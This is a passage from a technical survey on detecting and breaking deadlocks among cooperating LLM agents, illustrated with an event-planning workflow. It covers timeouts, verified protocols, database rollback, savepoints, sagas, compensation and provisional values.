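A timeout raises an alarm when a wait lasts longer than a set time. It doesn't need a wait graph, so it also catches lost replies, crashed agents and suppliers that have gone out of business, all of which can cause long waits without a loop.

Choosing the length of the timeout is difficult. If agent I had sent the invitations, the guests might still take a week to answer, so a one-hour timeout on D's wait for the headcount would expire even though everything was working. A two-week timeout would allow for slow guests, but if D and I were deadlocked, the venue might rent out the room before anyone noticed. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of waits. If each healthy wait has a 1% chance of exceeding its limit, and the waits are independent, a workflow with 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one.

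A spending limit stops an agent after a set number of tokens, model calls or dollars. It would never catch the deadlock between agents D and I, because blocked agents use none of these. It would catch agents I and B passing a guest's hotel question back and forth, but it would also cut off a long negotiation with the venue one message before a discount was agreed.

Timeouts are therefore more useful for starting a search than for deciding what is wrong. When D's wait exceeds its limit, the orchestrator can search the graph. If it finds the loop with I, D is deadlocked and more time won't help. If the path leads to F and F is still comparing timetables, the orchestrator can extend the limit. If F has produced nothing for an hour, the orchestrator can check whether it has crashed.

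### Waits that exist only in words

All the graph methods depend on the software detecting when an agent is waiting. But D might write "I'll hold off on the contract until we have numbers" and end its turn. The orchestrator then registers that D has stopped but draws no arrow from D to another agent. *SyncPlan* gives "attack after your teammate arrives" as an example of an ordinary-language instruction that the code carrying out a plan can't reliably check. It has the model write each wait in a fixed format instead. The event team could do the same with a tool call that names the missing output and the agent that should supply it, provided the agents use it.

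A second language model could also read the agents' instructions and messages and fill in the missing arrows. It would find the conflict between D and I if it saw both sets of instructions. But it could overlook a dependency or invent one, so the orchestrator should check any inferred arrow in a loop by asking the agent concerned whether it really is waiting, before anyone acts on that loop.

Another approach looks at what agents do rather than what they write. *LLMDR* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model this way in path-finding, where many agents cross a map to their own destinations without colliding. A separate model, trained for path-finding, chooses the ordinary moves. The system simulates the next 16 moves, then gives the language model the destination and first four positions of each agent that fails to arrive in the simulation, and of the agents nearby.

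The language model is prompted to treat an agent as deadlocked if it isn't moving or is wandering, and as healthy if it has arrived or is moving consistently. The model then groups deadlocked agents that are close together and chooses whether to have one agent go first while the others make way, or to have them all move away from the centre of the group. A conventional algorithm turns this choice into moves that avoid collisions.

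On a warehouse map with 300 test cases for each number of agents, the share of cases in which every agent arrived in time rose.

| Model choosing the ordinary moves | 32 agents, alone | 32 agents, with LLMDR | 64 agents, alone | 64 agents, with LLMDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHC | 28% | 94% | 1% | 83% |
| DCC | 58% | 93% | 14% | 74% |
| EPH (without its own added strategies) | 52% | 90% | 6% | 68% |

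With only four agents, all three succeeded at least 99% of the time without help, so there was little to gain. The improvement at 64 agents is large, but these figures measure detection and rescue together, so they don't show how often the language model correctly identified which agents were stuck. A rescue can also help an agent that was only slow.

"No movement" and "wandering" also cover much more than deadlock. An agent that stands still may be letting another one past, and one that wanders may be in a livelock. In path-finding this hardly matters, because a mistaken rescue adds at most a detour of 16 moves before the system checks again. The event team has no such safety margin, and it can't simulate how its guests will reply. Seo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A newer model would probably judge the positions better, but it couldn't tell a deadlock between D and I from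 a slow reply without knowing their instructions.

### Ruling out deadlocks before the agents start

Designers can also prevent some deadlocks before the agents run. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, a designer writes one script for the whole team, and a program derives each agent's part from it. A line in which agent I sends the headcount to agent D becomes a "send" in I's part and a "receive" in D's, so no agent waits for a message that no other agent is supposed to send.

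The derived program makes an agent send extra messages announcing each decision to every agent whose part may depend on it. For example, suppose one agent repeats a task for as long as a coin lands heads, and a second agent has to do something in each round. The second agent can't see the coin, so without these messages it wouldn't know when to stop. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof that the derived parts can't deadlock.

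D's and I's conflicting instructions would be hard to write as a script of this kind. The designer would have to put either the headcount or the address first, and would notice that the agent sending it had nothing confirmed to send. The designer might then decide that D should work from an estimate, though the proof doesn't establish whether the estimate is good.

It also assumes that messages between any two agents arrive in order, that their contents are of the expected type and that every loop ends. A call to a model can still hang, so the orchestrator needs timeouts while the agents are running. The researchers leave these timeouts to future work.

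A language model can write the script too, but a script that can't deadlock may still be wrong. In a small test, models had to divide an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. All ten of GPT-4.1's scripts passed the checks on the first attempt, but only six gave the right answer. Three weaker models never produced a valid script, even with eight attempts per run.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a system that prevents a different kind of standstill. An agent can send a question and sleep until the answer comes. The question wakes its recipient, and if the recipient then goes to sleep, the sender wakes up. If an arrow runs from each sleeping agent to the one whose answer it needs, a standstill would be a loop of arrows. An agent loses all its own arrows when a question wakes it. The new arrow therefore points to an agent with no arrows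 leading out, so it can't complete a loop.

Agent D would ask for the headcount and fall asleep. Agent I would then wake, ask for the address and fall asleep, which would wake D. D could now see I's question and would have a chance to notice the problem, but it would still have no headcount. If it simply asked again, the two agents would wake each other indefinitely, turning the deadlock into a livelock, which a spending limit would catch.

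The guarantee covers only this way of sleeping. Programs that agents start in the background can still wait for one another forever. O'Connor writes only that the code "appears to" prevent the badly timed events that would break the argument, and the argument describes a version of the messaging system that a later release replaced. The experiments also did not test the guarantee very hard. On ordinary coding tasks, the agents hardly ever used helpers. In three simple games, the agents were instructed to manage helpers that ran in parallel. GPT-5.4 did so correctly in 9 of 24 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.

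A third way is to write the protocol first and test it exhaustively. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes out which agents may message each other, which locks they share and what each agent does step by step. A program called a model checker, which takes descriptions written in the specification language TLA+, then tries every possible order of those steps and every choice the agents can make. If it finds a deadlock, it returns the sequence of steps that leads to it, and the language model uses this to repair the protocol.

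In one task, seven agents wrote a survey paper together. The checker found that a central agent could finish while another was still revising, which would stall three more agents downstream. After two repairs, the checker examined 7.7 million possible states and found no faults. All 48 tasks in the test eventually passed, 30 at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. Each check took less than a minute.

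The agents then received their parts of the protocol as prompts. Under the same conditions, deadlocks or livelocks occurred in 14.1% of runs with checked protocols and 31.1% of runs with unchecked ones. Some runs with checked protocols still failed because a language model can read a correct protocol and still skip a step. The monitoring software blocked any message or lock that the protocol didn't include, but it didn't stop an agent from sending a permitted message at the wrong time. In a separate comparison of ways to run the agents, 8.8% of the monitored runs still deadlocked for this reason. Xia and colleagues suggest also tracking how far each agent has got in its part.

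The check assumes a maximum number of messages queued between any two agents, and reports a fault if the protocol could exceed it. It doesn't look for livelock, or for an agent that others keep pushing to the back of the queue. The orchestrator must detect both at run time, along with any deadlock caused by an agent that departs from the protocol.

For the event, the checker would have found the conflict between D and I before F bought any tickets. But the easiest repair might be to let D sign without a headcount. The checker would accept that because it tests whether the agents can finish and has no information about why someone wanted D to wait.

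## Which actions cannot be undone

When an orchestrator finds a deadlock, it could cancel one of the agents involved and undo its changes, as databases do with transactions. That can work if the agent has changed only files and records that the orchestrator controls, but many of an agent's actions affect things outside the orchestrator's control.

### How a database breaks a deadlock

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. According to *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981), every transaction either commits, which makes all its changes permanent, or aborts, which leaves none of them in place. The database can abort a transaction because it keeps a log of the old and new values of everything the transaction changes.

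Suppose the company keeps the event's budget in a database, with $4,000 for travel and $3,000 for catering, and two transfers run at once. Transfer 1 moves $500 from travel to catering. It has locked the travel row and reduced it to $3,500. Transfer 2 moves $200 from catering to travel. It has locked the catering row and reduced it to $2,800. Each now needs the row that the other has locked. The database breaks the deadlock as follows:

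1. It chooses a victim, say transfer 2.
2. It reads the victim's log entries backwards and puts catering back to $3,000.
3. It releases the victim's lock, so transfer 1 can finish, leaving $3,500 in each row.
4. The program that requested transfer 2 runs it again, leaving $3,300 for catering and $3,700 for travel.

Some databases abort the transaction that has changed the least data, because it takes the least work to undo. Others choose by age. Under a rule called wound-wait, an older transaction aborts a younger one that holds a lock it needs, while a younger transaction waits for an older one to release its lock. Because transactions wait only for older ones, the waits can't form a loop. Yoo, Moon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Deadlock Handling with Redo Log-Based Speculative Versioning under High Contention* that the rule also aborts some transactions that weren't deadlocked.

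Yoo and colleagues' own system grants locks without checking for loops, searches for loops in the background, and aborts a transaction only when it finds one. It can let deadlocks form because it keeps each transaction's changes in a separate copy until the transaction commits, so aborting means discarding the copy. They warn that if aborts became frequent, the wasted work could outweigh the gain.

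Database deadlocks were so rare in 1981 that Gray wrote they "seem to be miracles". But he also reported that their frequency rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size makes them 16 times as frequent. An agent's task that runs for days and touches many records is a very large transaction by this measure.

### Why rollback fails outside the database

Rollback requires an earlier state that the software can restore. The database could undo Transfer 2 because the log contained the old figure and the database controlled the catering row. Like a restart, a rollback can reset Agent F's context, its saved files and the orchestrator's list of finished steps, but it cannot undo F's purchase, because the bank and the airline keep the records of it.

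Gray had already allowed for such cases by sorting actions into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, don't need undoing. Protected actions, such as ordinary database changes, can and must be undone if the transaction aborts. Real actions, such as paying out cash from a machine, can't be undone. Gray illustrates the difference with Theseus, who unwound a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let him undo his entry, but he couldn't undo killing the Minotaur. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as examples of real actions.

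Many companies offer their own way to undo an action. A hotel, for example, may have a cancellation page that an agent can use, but the hotel sets the terms, carries out the cancellation and can refuse it. Gray wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles" when a travel agent arranges flights, cars and hotels, because each booking is a finished transaction with another company and the travel agent can't abort it alone.

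Undoing one agent's work may also require undoing another's. If agent D saved a provisional address and agent I emailed it to 120 guests, the guests would still have the address after the saved copy was deleted. Databases avoid this by hiding a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. Agents that divide a task can't hide all their unfinished work, because they need one another's outputs to make progress.

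If none of an agent's actions has reached an outside party, these problems don't arise, and rollback is often the simplest remedy. Parts of rollback can still be used when some actions have reached one.

### Holding actions back until the end

Gray recommends postponing real actions until the transaction commits. The database logs each action and performs it only once nothing can abort the transaction. It also gives each action a sequence number, so that it can discard duplicates if the computer crashes and repeats the postponed actions. The "undo send" button in an email program works similarly. The program delays the message for a few seconds, during which the button can cancel it.

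If agent F had chosen the flight seats but waited to buy them until everything else was settled, cancelling the whole workflow would have cost nothing. But the fare might rise or the seats might sell out in the meantime. The purchase could then fail at the end, after D had signed a venue contract for speakers who could no longer attend.

Holding an action back doesn't work when a later step needs someone's response to it. The headcount, for example, comes from replies to the invitations. Holding the invitations until every other step was complete would create another deadlock, because the orchestrator would be waiting for D while D waited for replies to invitations that nobody had received. A cash machine avoids this problem because it pays out the money last and no other step depends on what the customer does with it.

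### Going back only part of the way

A savepoint is a point in a transaction that the software can return to without undoing earlier work. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager*, by Gray, McJones and colleagues, describes an experimental database whose programs could undo some of their effects as well as commit or abort. Gray later suggested savepoints for transactions lasting days, so that restarting the computer wouldn't discard them entirely.

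A real system developed a fault in 2026 because it used a full rollback where it needed a savepoint. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows a coding agent, Claude Code, as it repaired software that sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email. Two database transactions had deadlocked. The log available to the agent had cut off the report of which transactions were involved, so the agent couldn't remove the cause. It wrote code to retry the failed step after a deadlock.

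Between attempts, the code called `rollback()`, which discarded everything the transaction hadn't yet committed, including the messages an earlier step had prepared. The agent had wrongly written in a code comment that this would discard only the failed step's work. The rollback also invalidated the data the program had loaded, so the next read crashed. The fix was to put a savepoint before the failed step and retry from there, which left the earlier work intact.

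Another fault in the same software had the opposite cause. One step committed its queue of messages before a later step had checked them. If the later step failed, the unchecked messages stayed in the queue, where another part of the program could send them, and a customer might receive the same message twice. Here too, the repair was a savepoint, which replaced the early commit so that a failure would also remove the queued messages.

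Pinto worked at the company, directed the agent and classified its mistakes alone, so the study can't show how common such errors are. But the rollback error is well documented, because the code and its correction are in the project's history. The deadlock was between database transactions, not AI agents, and the lost work was confined to the database. Even there, the code rolled back further than the agent that wrote it had intended.

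For the event, the orchestrator could set a savepoint after F's purchase and the save-the-date emails, then restart D and I from there. Unlike a full restart, this would keep the record of the tickets, but D and I would wait for each other again because their deadlock doesn't depend on timing. Retrying worked for the budget transfers, whose deadlock did depend on timing, because transfer 1 had finished by the time transfer 2 ran again.

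A savepoint also covers only what the software controls. If a step hands a message to a delivery company and then fails, returning to the savepoint doesn't recall the message, and retrying the step may send a second one. The orchestrator should therefore keep its list of committed actions where a rollback won't erase it. *CoAgent*, the system by Lyu and colleagues, repairs conflicts between agents without rolling the agents back.

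### Offsetting a finished action

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. If an employer underpays someone, it makes a second payment for the difference, and both payments stay in the accounts. Gray proposes that every finished step supply the name and details of its compensating action, which the software would store in case it is needed. When a hotel booking succeeds, for example, the software would store the instruction to cancel that booking. If no program can compensate for a step, the compensating action can be a message to a person: "Help, I can't handle this".

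Compensation can leave the work of others in place. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may have led the shop to order new stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop can give a refund or store credit, and decide separately whether to cancel the order and whether to keep the customer on the list. The result must be consistent, but it needn't match what would have happened without the sale.

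Korth and his co-authors also require a compensation, once begun, to finish, because abandoning it halfway makes no sense. This requirement is harder for an agent to meet than for a database. If a hotel's cancellation page is down, the agent has to keep trying or hand the task to a person, perhaps while a deadline approaches.

Whether compensation is good enough depends on the action. It is more useful to specify who can undo the action, until when, how much money or effort that would take, and what traces would remain than to give the action a label such as "reversible".

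| Action | Who can undo it | Until when | At what cost | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent I saves a draft invitation | Agent I | Until someone uses the draft | Almost nothing | At most an old copy in a backup |
| Agent F books a refundable hotel room for a speaker | The hotel, at F's request | The hotel's cancellation deadline | Nothing before the deadline | A cancelled booking in the hotel's records |
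| Agent F buys a non-refundable ticket in a speaker's name | The airline, if it makes an exception | Whenever the airline decides | Up to the full price | The payment, and perhaps a cancelled ticket |
| Agent I emails 120 people | Nobody, though I can send a correction | No time after delivery | The readers' time and some of their trust | The original email and the correction |
| Agent D tells the venue the most that the company would pay | Nobody | No time after the venue learns it | Probably a higher price | What the venue's staff now know |

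Only the draft is not a committed action. The hotel booking is one because the hotel has to cancel it, but offsetting it costs little before the cancellation deadline. After the deadline, it may be as hard to reverse as the plane ticket. An orchestrator should therefore store the deadline as well as "refundable: yes".

Some leaked secrets are easier to deal with than the venue price. If D revealed a password, the company could make it useless by changing it, although that wouldn't reverse anything a thief had already done with it. The company can't do the same with the highest price it is willing to pay, unless it finds another venue.

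Payment systems have rules about when a transfer becomes final, so the parties can also agree in advance to allow more time to reverse it. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes such rules for purchases by agents. A settlement would stay provisional until the evidence that the seller had delivered met an agreed standard, all conflicts were resolved and the time for appeals had run out. This would allow more time than most sellers do now, but only with sellers and payment services that accepted the rules. It wouldn't help an agent take back an email it had sent or a secret it had revealed.

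### Sagas and the order of steps

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem turned compensation into a general method in 1987. Their saga is a long transaction made of shorter ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Every step $T_i$ has a compensating action $C_i$. A saga either completes all its steps or, if it fails after step $j$, compensates for the finished ones in reverse order:

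$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1.$$

A saga doesn't have to hold locks for days because each step commits immediately. But other programs can see and use a step's results before the saga has finished, so a compensation may come after someone has already acted on them.

Later work on transactions that span several systems divides steps into three classes. A **compensatable** step has an action that can offset it. A **retriable** step will eventually succeed if the software keeps trying. A **pivot** may fail permanently, and nothing can offset it if it succeeds. The safe order is compensatable steps, then the pivot, then retriable steps. If anything fails before or at the pivot, the software compensates for the finished steps. After the pivot, it retries the remaining steps until they succeed.

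For a simpler event, agent F could book a refundable hotel room, agent D could then sign the venue contract, and agent I could email the invitations last. The room is compensatable, the contract is a pivot, and the email is retriable because the mail server can try again after a failure. If the venue refused to sign, the hotel could cancel the room. If the mail server broke down after agent D had signed, the invitations would go out later.

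The five agents' event doesn't fit this order. The plane tickets are a pivot too, since the flight may be sold out and the airline won't give a refund. One pivot has to come first, and if the other then fails, the company is left with tickets and no venue, or a venue and no speakers. D's instructions also require a headcount before it signs, which puts the invitations before the contract. The classes show which steps are dangerous to take early, but the steps can't follow the safe order when their dependencies require a different one.

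A saga also begins compensating only when a step fails, and D and I haven't reported any failure. If the orchestrator treated the deadlock alarm as a failure, compensating would mean telling 120 people to ignore the date and asking the airline for a refund it doesn't owe. That would be a large loss over a missing headcount, and it wouldn't end the deadlock.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to agents built on language models. People first agree on a plan. A language model then works out the steps and their dependencies, and creates two agents for each step, one to carry it out and one to compensate for it. A separate validation agent checks every output before the system accepts it. If a step fails, a coordinator uses the dependencies to find which finished steps the failure affects, and runs their compensations in reverse order.

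Chang and Geng's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a budget of $5,000. To undo a flight booking, a compensating agent cancels the flight, releases the seat, collects a refund and restores the budget. Compensation for the hotel and train follows each provider's cancellation policy. They describe the result of a failure as a return to the earlier state. That fits a fully refundable fare, but F's tickets would leave the budget $1,800 short whatever the compensating agent did.

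A March 2025 test compared the system with Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and GPT-o1 on four planning problems. In one problem, several friends have to collect a gift and some clothes and reach a wedding in time for photographs. An accident then triples the driving times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set out for the airport at 1:00, although the driver had already arrived there by 12:40 under the earlier plan. Claude 3.7 detected the accident but didn't allow extra time for the drive away from the airport.

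*SagaLLM* guards against such errors by keeping a log of completed actions that no later plan can change.

The evidence for the system as a whole is limited. Chang and Geng give examples of plans but no success rates. They write that only *SagaLLM* handled the accident correctly, yet they also call GPT-o1's plan feasible, and in that plan everyone reaches the wedding 20 minutes early. The models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Above all, the test problems involved scheduling drives, errands and cooking. No agent had to get money back from an airline or a hotel, so the tests don't show how well the compensations would work with real companies.

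### Actions whose outcome is still unknown

An orchestrator can answer the four questions about an action only if it knows whether the action happened. Suppose agent F buys the two tickets separately, for $900 each. The airline confirms the first. F requests the second payment, but no reply arrives before the time limit, and the orchestrator pauses F. The second payment is now in doubt. It may have gone through and only the reply was lost, it may still be in a queue, or it may never have reached the payment company.

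*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that pausing an agent such as F stops new requests but doesn't recall one already sent, which may complete minutes later. If F buys the ticket again, the company may pay twice, but if it assumes the payment succeeded, a speaker may have no seat.

They define two properties that a company might want before closing its books. *Future-effect exclusion* means that no further payment can happen under permission given earlier. *Exact closure* means this and also a complete account of which payments did happen. To achieve both, a trusted payment service stands between the agents and the payment company and follows three rules:

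- **Record before granting.** The service writes each payment in a permanent journal before giving permission to make it.
- **Fence admission.** To close a period, the service stops accepting new payments and giving new permissions, which fixes the list of payments it has to account for.
- **Discharge and report.** The service waits until every outstanding permission has led to a payment or become permanently unusable, and then obtains a true outcome for every payment on the list.

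A time limit or a request to cancel doesn't count as discharge, because the payment could still go through. The table shows what happens to F's two tickets after the service stops accepting new payments.

| Stage | Permissions still usable | Payments made | What the service knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second payment is in a queue | Second | First | The first went through |
| The second payment goes through, but the reply is lost | None | Both | The first went through |
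| The service asks the payment company | None | Both | Both went through |

In the middle row, no further payment can happen, but the service can't yet determine that or account for the second ticket. It has the same information in the first two rows.

The proof uses the journal $J$, the set of usable permissions $R$ and the set of completed payments $E$. At every moment,

$$R \cup E \subseteq J,$$

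because the service gives permission only for payments in the journal, and a payment needs permission. Once the service stops accepting new payments, $J$ can't grow. If $R$ is then empty, no later step can add to $E$. If the reports for everything in $J$ are true as well, they identify exactly the payments in $E$. The proof checker Lean verified the argument. When Nandi and colleagues removed eight of its premises in turn, such as recording before granting, Lean rejected the proof each time.

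The proof assumes that every payment goes through the service. If F also had a company card that bypassed the service, payments on that card would not appear in the journal. The proof also assumes that agents can't alter the journal, and that a payment can't go through after the payment company reports it cancelled. A company using the method would have to make sure itself that these assumptions hold.

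Nandi and colleagues tested a working version of the service with a simulated payment company. The service handled all 864 combinations of event order, lost replies and restarts correctly. It closed the books in 768 of them and left them open in the other 96, where a permission was still outstanding. In another test, scripts took the place of AI agents and requested payments in five different ways. The service sent each payment only once, however often a script repeated the request.

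The scripts that repeated their requests or read the service's stored status got no new information about the outcome. The scripts that made the service query the payment company again resolved six of eight cases. In the other two, the payment was still pending, and another query couldn't speed it up. The tests didn't include a language model or a real payment company, so they are stronger evidence for the service's logic than for its reliability in use.

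For the event, the orchestrator should have the service check the second payment before F does anything else about that ticket. Until the service answers, agent B should keep the $900 reserved, because the company may already have spent it, and agent I shouldn't tell the speaker there is a seat.

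## Ways to free a blocked step while completed actions stand

An orchestrator that can't undo the tickets and emails can still change the steps that no agent has taken. For example, it can give agent D an estimated headcount or tell agent I to send the invitations without an address. A release rule is a rule that frees a blocked step and leaves every committed action in place.

### What counts as a release

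Let $S$ be the set of committed actions that stand before someone intervenes, and $S'$ the set that stand afterwards. The intervention is a release if at least one blocked step can now proceed and

$$S \subseteq S'.$$

For the event, $S$ contains two ticket purchases and 120 emails. $S'$ must contain all of them, and it may be larger because the freed step may sign a contract or send more emails.

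An action stands until somebody offsets it. The test needs this condition because compensation leaves the original payment in the accounts, so checking only the history would never rule compensation out. If the airline refunded a ticket, the purchase would no longer stand, and an intervention that relied on the refund would not be a release, even if it was sensible. A payment in doubt belongs in $S$ until someone establishes that it failed.

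Sagas have the looser goal of ending the workflow in an acceptable state. The company could get its money back from the airline, move the event to another month and send all 120 people a correction. That might produce a good event, but the purchases would no longer stand. Conversely, a release can leave every earlier action standing and still end badly. If D signs a contract for 80 people and 110 come, 30 guests have no seat.

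### Supplying a provisional value

A provisional value is a stand-in for an output that has not arrived, marked for later correction. If two-thirds of the people on the guest list usually come to the company's events, the orchestrator can give D a provisional headcount of 80. D signs the contract and passes the address to agent I, which sends the invitations. The replies produce the real headcount, which could not have arrived until D acted on the estimate.

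An estimate can free the waiting step if there is some basis for it and the step can use an approximate answer. An estimate would work for a headcount but not for an address, which has to be exact. If agent I sent out the address of a room that D then failed to get, 120 people would have the wrong address.

Every value that depends on the estimate has to carry the provisional mark. Agent B's budget depends on D's quote, which depends on the estimate, so the budget is provisional too. If the mark is lost, the figure of 80 in B's budget looks like a fact, and nobody will think to correct it.

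### When the real output arrives

Suppose the venue charges $50 per person. D has signed for 80, and the contract lets D change the number to anything up to 100 until a week before the event. The next step depends on the replies.

| Real headcount | What the orchestrator does | Venue's charge |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Removes the provisional mark | $4,000 |
| 95 | Has D raise the number and B update the budget | $4,750 |
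| 110 | Has D raise the number to 100 and asks the manager about the other ten guests | $5,000 |

The contract stands in every case. If the reply count of 95 came in after the deadline, D could no longer correct the number, and the company would have 15 guests too many. A provisional value is therefore safest when the real one will arrive in time to adjust the step that used the estimate.

Only the steps that used the estimate need to be rechecked. F's flights don't depend on the headcount, so F can ignore the update. The orchestrator needs a record of which steps used the estimate, directly or through another agent's output, or it will have to ask every agent.

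Corrections can also set off more corrections. If a higher headcount made D move the event to a bigger room outside the city, some guests might drop out, and D might then move it back. Lyu and colleagues give an example with two agents, one of which sets $x$ to half of $y$ while the other sets $y$ to half of $x$. If both numbers start at 16 and the agents act at the same time, both become 8. Each agent then learns that the number it used has changed and corrects its own, so both become 4, then 2, and so on. This is a livelock because neither agent is blocked, but the corrections never end.

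Fixing an order in advance ends it. If the agent that sets $x$ ranks first, it sets $x$ to 8 and ignores later changes to $y$. The other agent learns that $x$ is 8, sets $y$ to 4 and stops, the same result as if the agents had worked one after the other. For the event, the manager could decide that once D has signed, a new headcount may change the number of seats but not the venue.

### Provisional reads in *CoAgent*

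In *CoAgent*, the system by Lyu and colleagues, agents treat everything they read as provisional. It works as follows:

1. The software ranks the agents at launch. The final result should match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads a file or a setting, it gets the value left by the agents up to its own place in the order. It carries on without waiting to find out whether an earlier-ranked agent will change the value again.
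3. If an earlier-ranked agent does change it, the software sends the reader a notice with the new value. The reader's language model judges whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
4. If two agents' changes have landed in the wrong order, the software reverses them and reapplies them in the right one. Each tool saves what it needs for the reversal before it runs.
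5. Emails and payments have no reversal, so the software holds them until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

Because of the last step, the software never has to reverse a committed action. The hold makes agents wait, but only for agents ranked before them, so these waits can't form a loop.

The researchers replayed one conflict under several methods. In this conflict, one agent repairs services that received a faulty software version while another prepares a trial copy (a "canary") of one of those services.

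| Method | Time | Correct result | What happened to the copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Yes | It started after the other had finished |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | It copied the faulty version |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Yes | It lost its work in a deadlock and started again |
| Abort and redo | 63.7 s | Yes | It finished, failed a check and started again |
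| Repair in place (*CoAgent*) | 32.8 s | Yes | It corrected one setting |

With locks, both agents began by reading widely, and each came to hold a read lock on something the other needed to change. They deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The software cancelled the copying agent, whose new attempt had to wait for the repairing agent to finish. The copying agent was suspended for about 21 seconds in total.

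Under abort and redo, agents run without locks, and before accepting an agent's work, the software checks whether anything the agent read has changed. The copying agent had begun by listing every service, so all three repairs counted as conflicts. The check didn't identify which repairs mattered, and the agent discarded about 32 seconds of work.

With in-place repair, the notice went out when the repairing agent changed the version, 15.7 seconds into the run. The copying agent reread the setting, concluded that only the version in its copy was wrong, and fixed it with one command. The correction was complete 6.4 seconds after the change, compared with about 29 seconds under abort and redo. The run used 20% more tokens than one in which the agents worked in turn.

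The full test had ten pairs of tasks with ten trials of each. On average, repair in place was 1.4 times as fast as working in turn and used 15% more tokens. Locks were only 1.04 times as fast as working in turn. Abort and redo was 0.93 times as fast and used 83% more tokens. Repair in place gave a correct result about 5% less often than working in turn, because in five of the 100 trials the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered to its task.

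These averages come from conflicts that the researchers built by hand. They took five office tasks and five cloud-repair tasks from existing collections, in which agents never compete, and wrote a second task to conflict with each one. Every trial had two agents, both running DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model. A larger team would presumably produce more notices and so more chances to misjudge one. *Position* (2026), which argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are fundamentally problems of concurrent access to shared data, expects such conflicts to be less of a risk when agents have separate inputs.

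In a separate test of whether reversals are available in practice, one agent built tools on request for another agent to use on 71 cloud-repair tasks. All 12 tools that changed anything had a working reversal. The second agent completed 63 tasks with the tools built for it, while an agent with an ordinary command line completed 45. This is encouraging for software settings, whose old values can be saved and restored. It provides little evidence about work that consists mostly of emails and purchases, where agents would spend much of their time waiting for earlier-ranked agents to finish.

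*CoAgent* wouldn't free agents D and I. Its guarantee assumes that the agents' tasks would succeed if the agents worked one at a time, in any order. If agent D went first, it would have no headcount, and if agent I went first, it would have no address. Lyu and colleagues class such cases as errors in specifying the tasks. Unlike the copying agent, which could read an out-of-date version number, agent D has no headcount to read yet, so someone has to make one up.

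### Relaxing the condition

The orchestrator can also relax the condition that the blocked step is waiting on. Every set of outputs that satisfied the old condition still satisfies the relaxed one, and some other sets do too. For a step that needs $k$ of $n$ outputs, this means lowering $k$.

Agent I's instructions could change from "send the invitations when you have the address" to "send the invitations with the date and the city, and say that the address will follow". The guests can then reply, D gets a real headcount and signs, and agent I sends the address in a second email. Nobody has to estimate the headcount and correct it later. This requires 120 more emails, and some guests may accept and then withdraw once they see where the venue is.

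One could instead relax D's condition and let it sign without a headcount if the contract allows the number of seats to change later. Such a contract would still protect the company from most of the cost of empty seats. Simply telling D to sign anyway would free it just as quickly but remove that protection.

Relaxing a condition therefore requires someone who knows why it is there and has the authority to change it. If an agent can relax its own conditions whenever it gets stuck, they don't really constrain it. The same applies to an orchestrator, unless its instructions list the conditions it may change.

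### Getting the output from another agent

Sometimes a different agent can produce the missing output. D needs a headcount, and any reliable one will do. The orchestrator could start a sixth agent that polls the guests on whether they can come on the date. The poll doesn't need an address, so the new agent isn't part of the loop.

The address is harder to replace because only someone who has reached an agreement with a venue can confirm an address. A second agent could negotiate with another venue, but it would also need a headcount if it had the same instructions as D.

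Substitution is most useful when an agent has crashed or stopped responding. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) describes a manager program that assigns jobs, such as turning a PDF into text, to several workers. Each worker estimates how long the job will take, and the one with the lowest estimate gets it. If that worker then crashes, the manager program receives no error message and no further updates about the job.

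The manager therefore sets a deadline of twice the worker's estimate plus 30 seconds, so a job estimated at 2 seconds gets 34 seconds. It stores the deadline in a database, where it survives a restart of the manager. It checks once a second for jobs that are past their deadlines and puts them up for negotiation again.

A worker that was only slow may still deliver a result after the job has gone to another worker. The manager therefore numbers each attempt and accepts a result only if the job is still open and both the attempt number and the worker match the current assignment. For example, if worker 1 received the job as attempt 1 and worker 2 then received it as attempt 2, the manager ignores a later result from worker 1.

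In an earlier version, a manager that had just restarted checked for overdue jobs before reading the results that had arrived in the meantime, so it reran finished jobs. It now waits five seconds before checking, which usually avoids the problem.

Extracting text from a PDF twice does no harm. But if the job were to buy a plane ticket, ignoring the slow worker's result wouldn't cancel its purchase, so the orchestrator would have to check whether the first attempt went through before anyone reassigned the job.

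### Taking back something held but unused

If one agent is holding a resource that it hasn't used, the orchestrator can give it to another. In Coffman and colleagues' terms, this removes the "no preemption" condition. Preemption in a database usually means undoing work, but here there is nothing to undo because the holder hasn't used the resource.

Neither agent D nor agent I holds anything that would help the other, so this rule can't free them. But suppose D is $500 short of the venue's deposit, and the orchestrator has reserved $600 for agent C to hire a second camera that the company has since decided it doesn't need. The orchestrator can move $500 of that reserve to D without changing any committed action.

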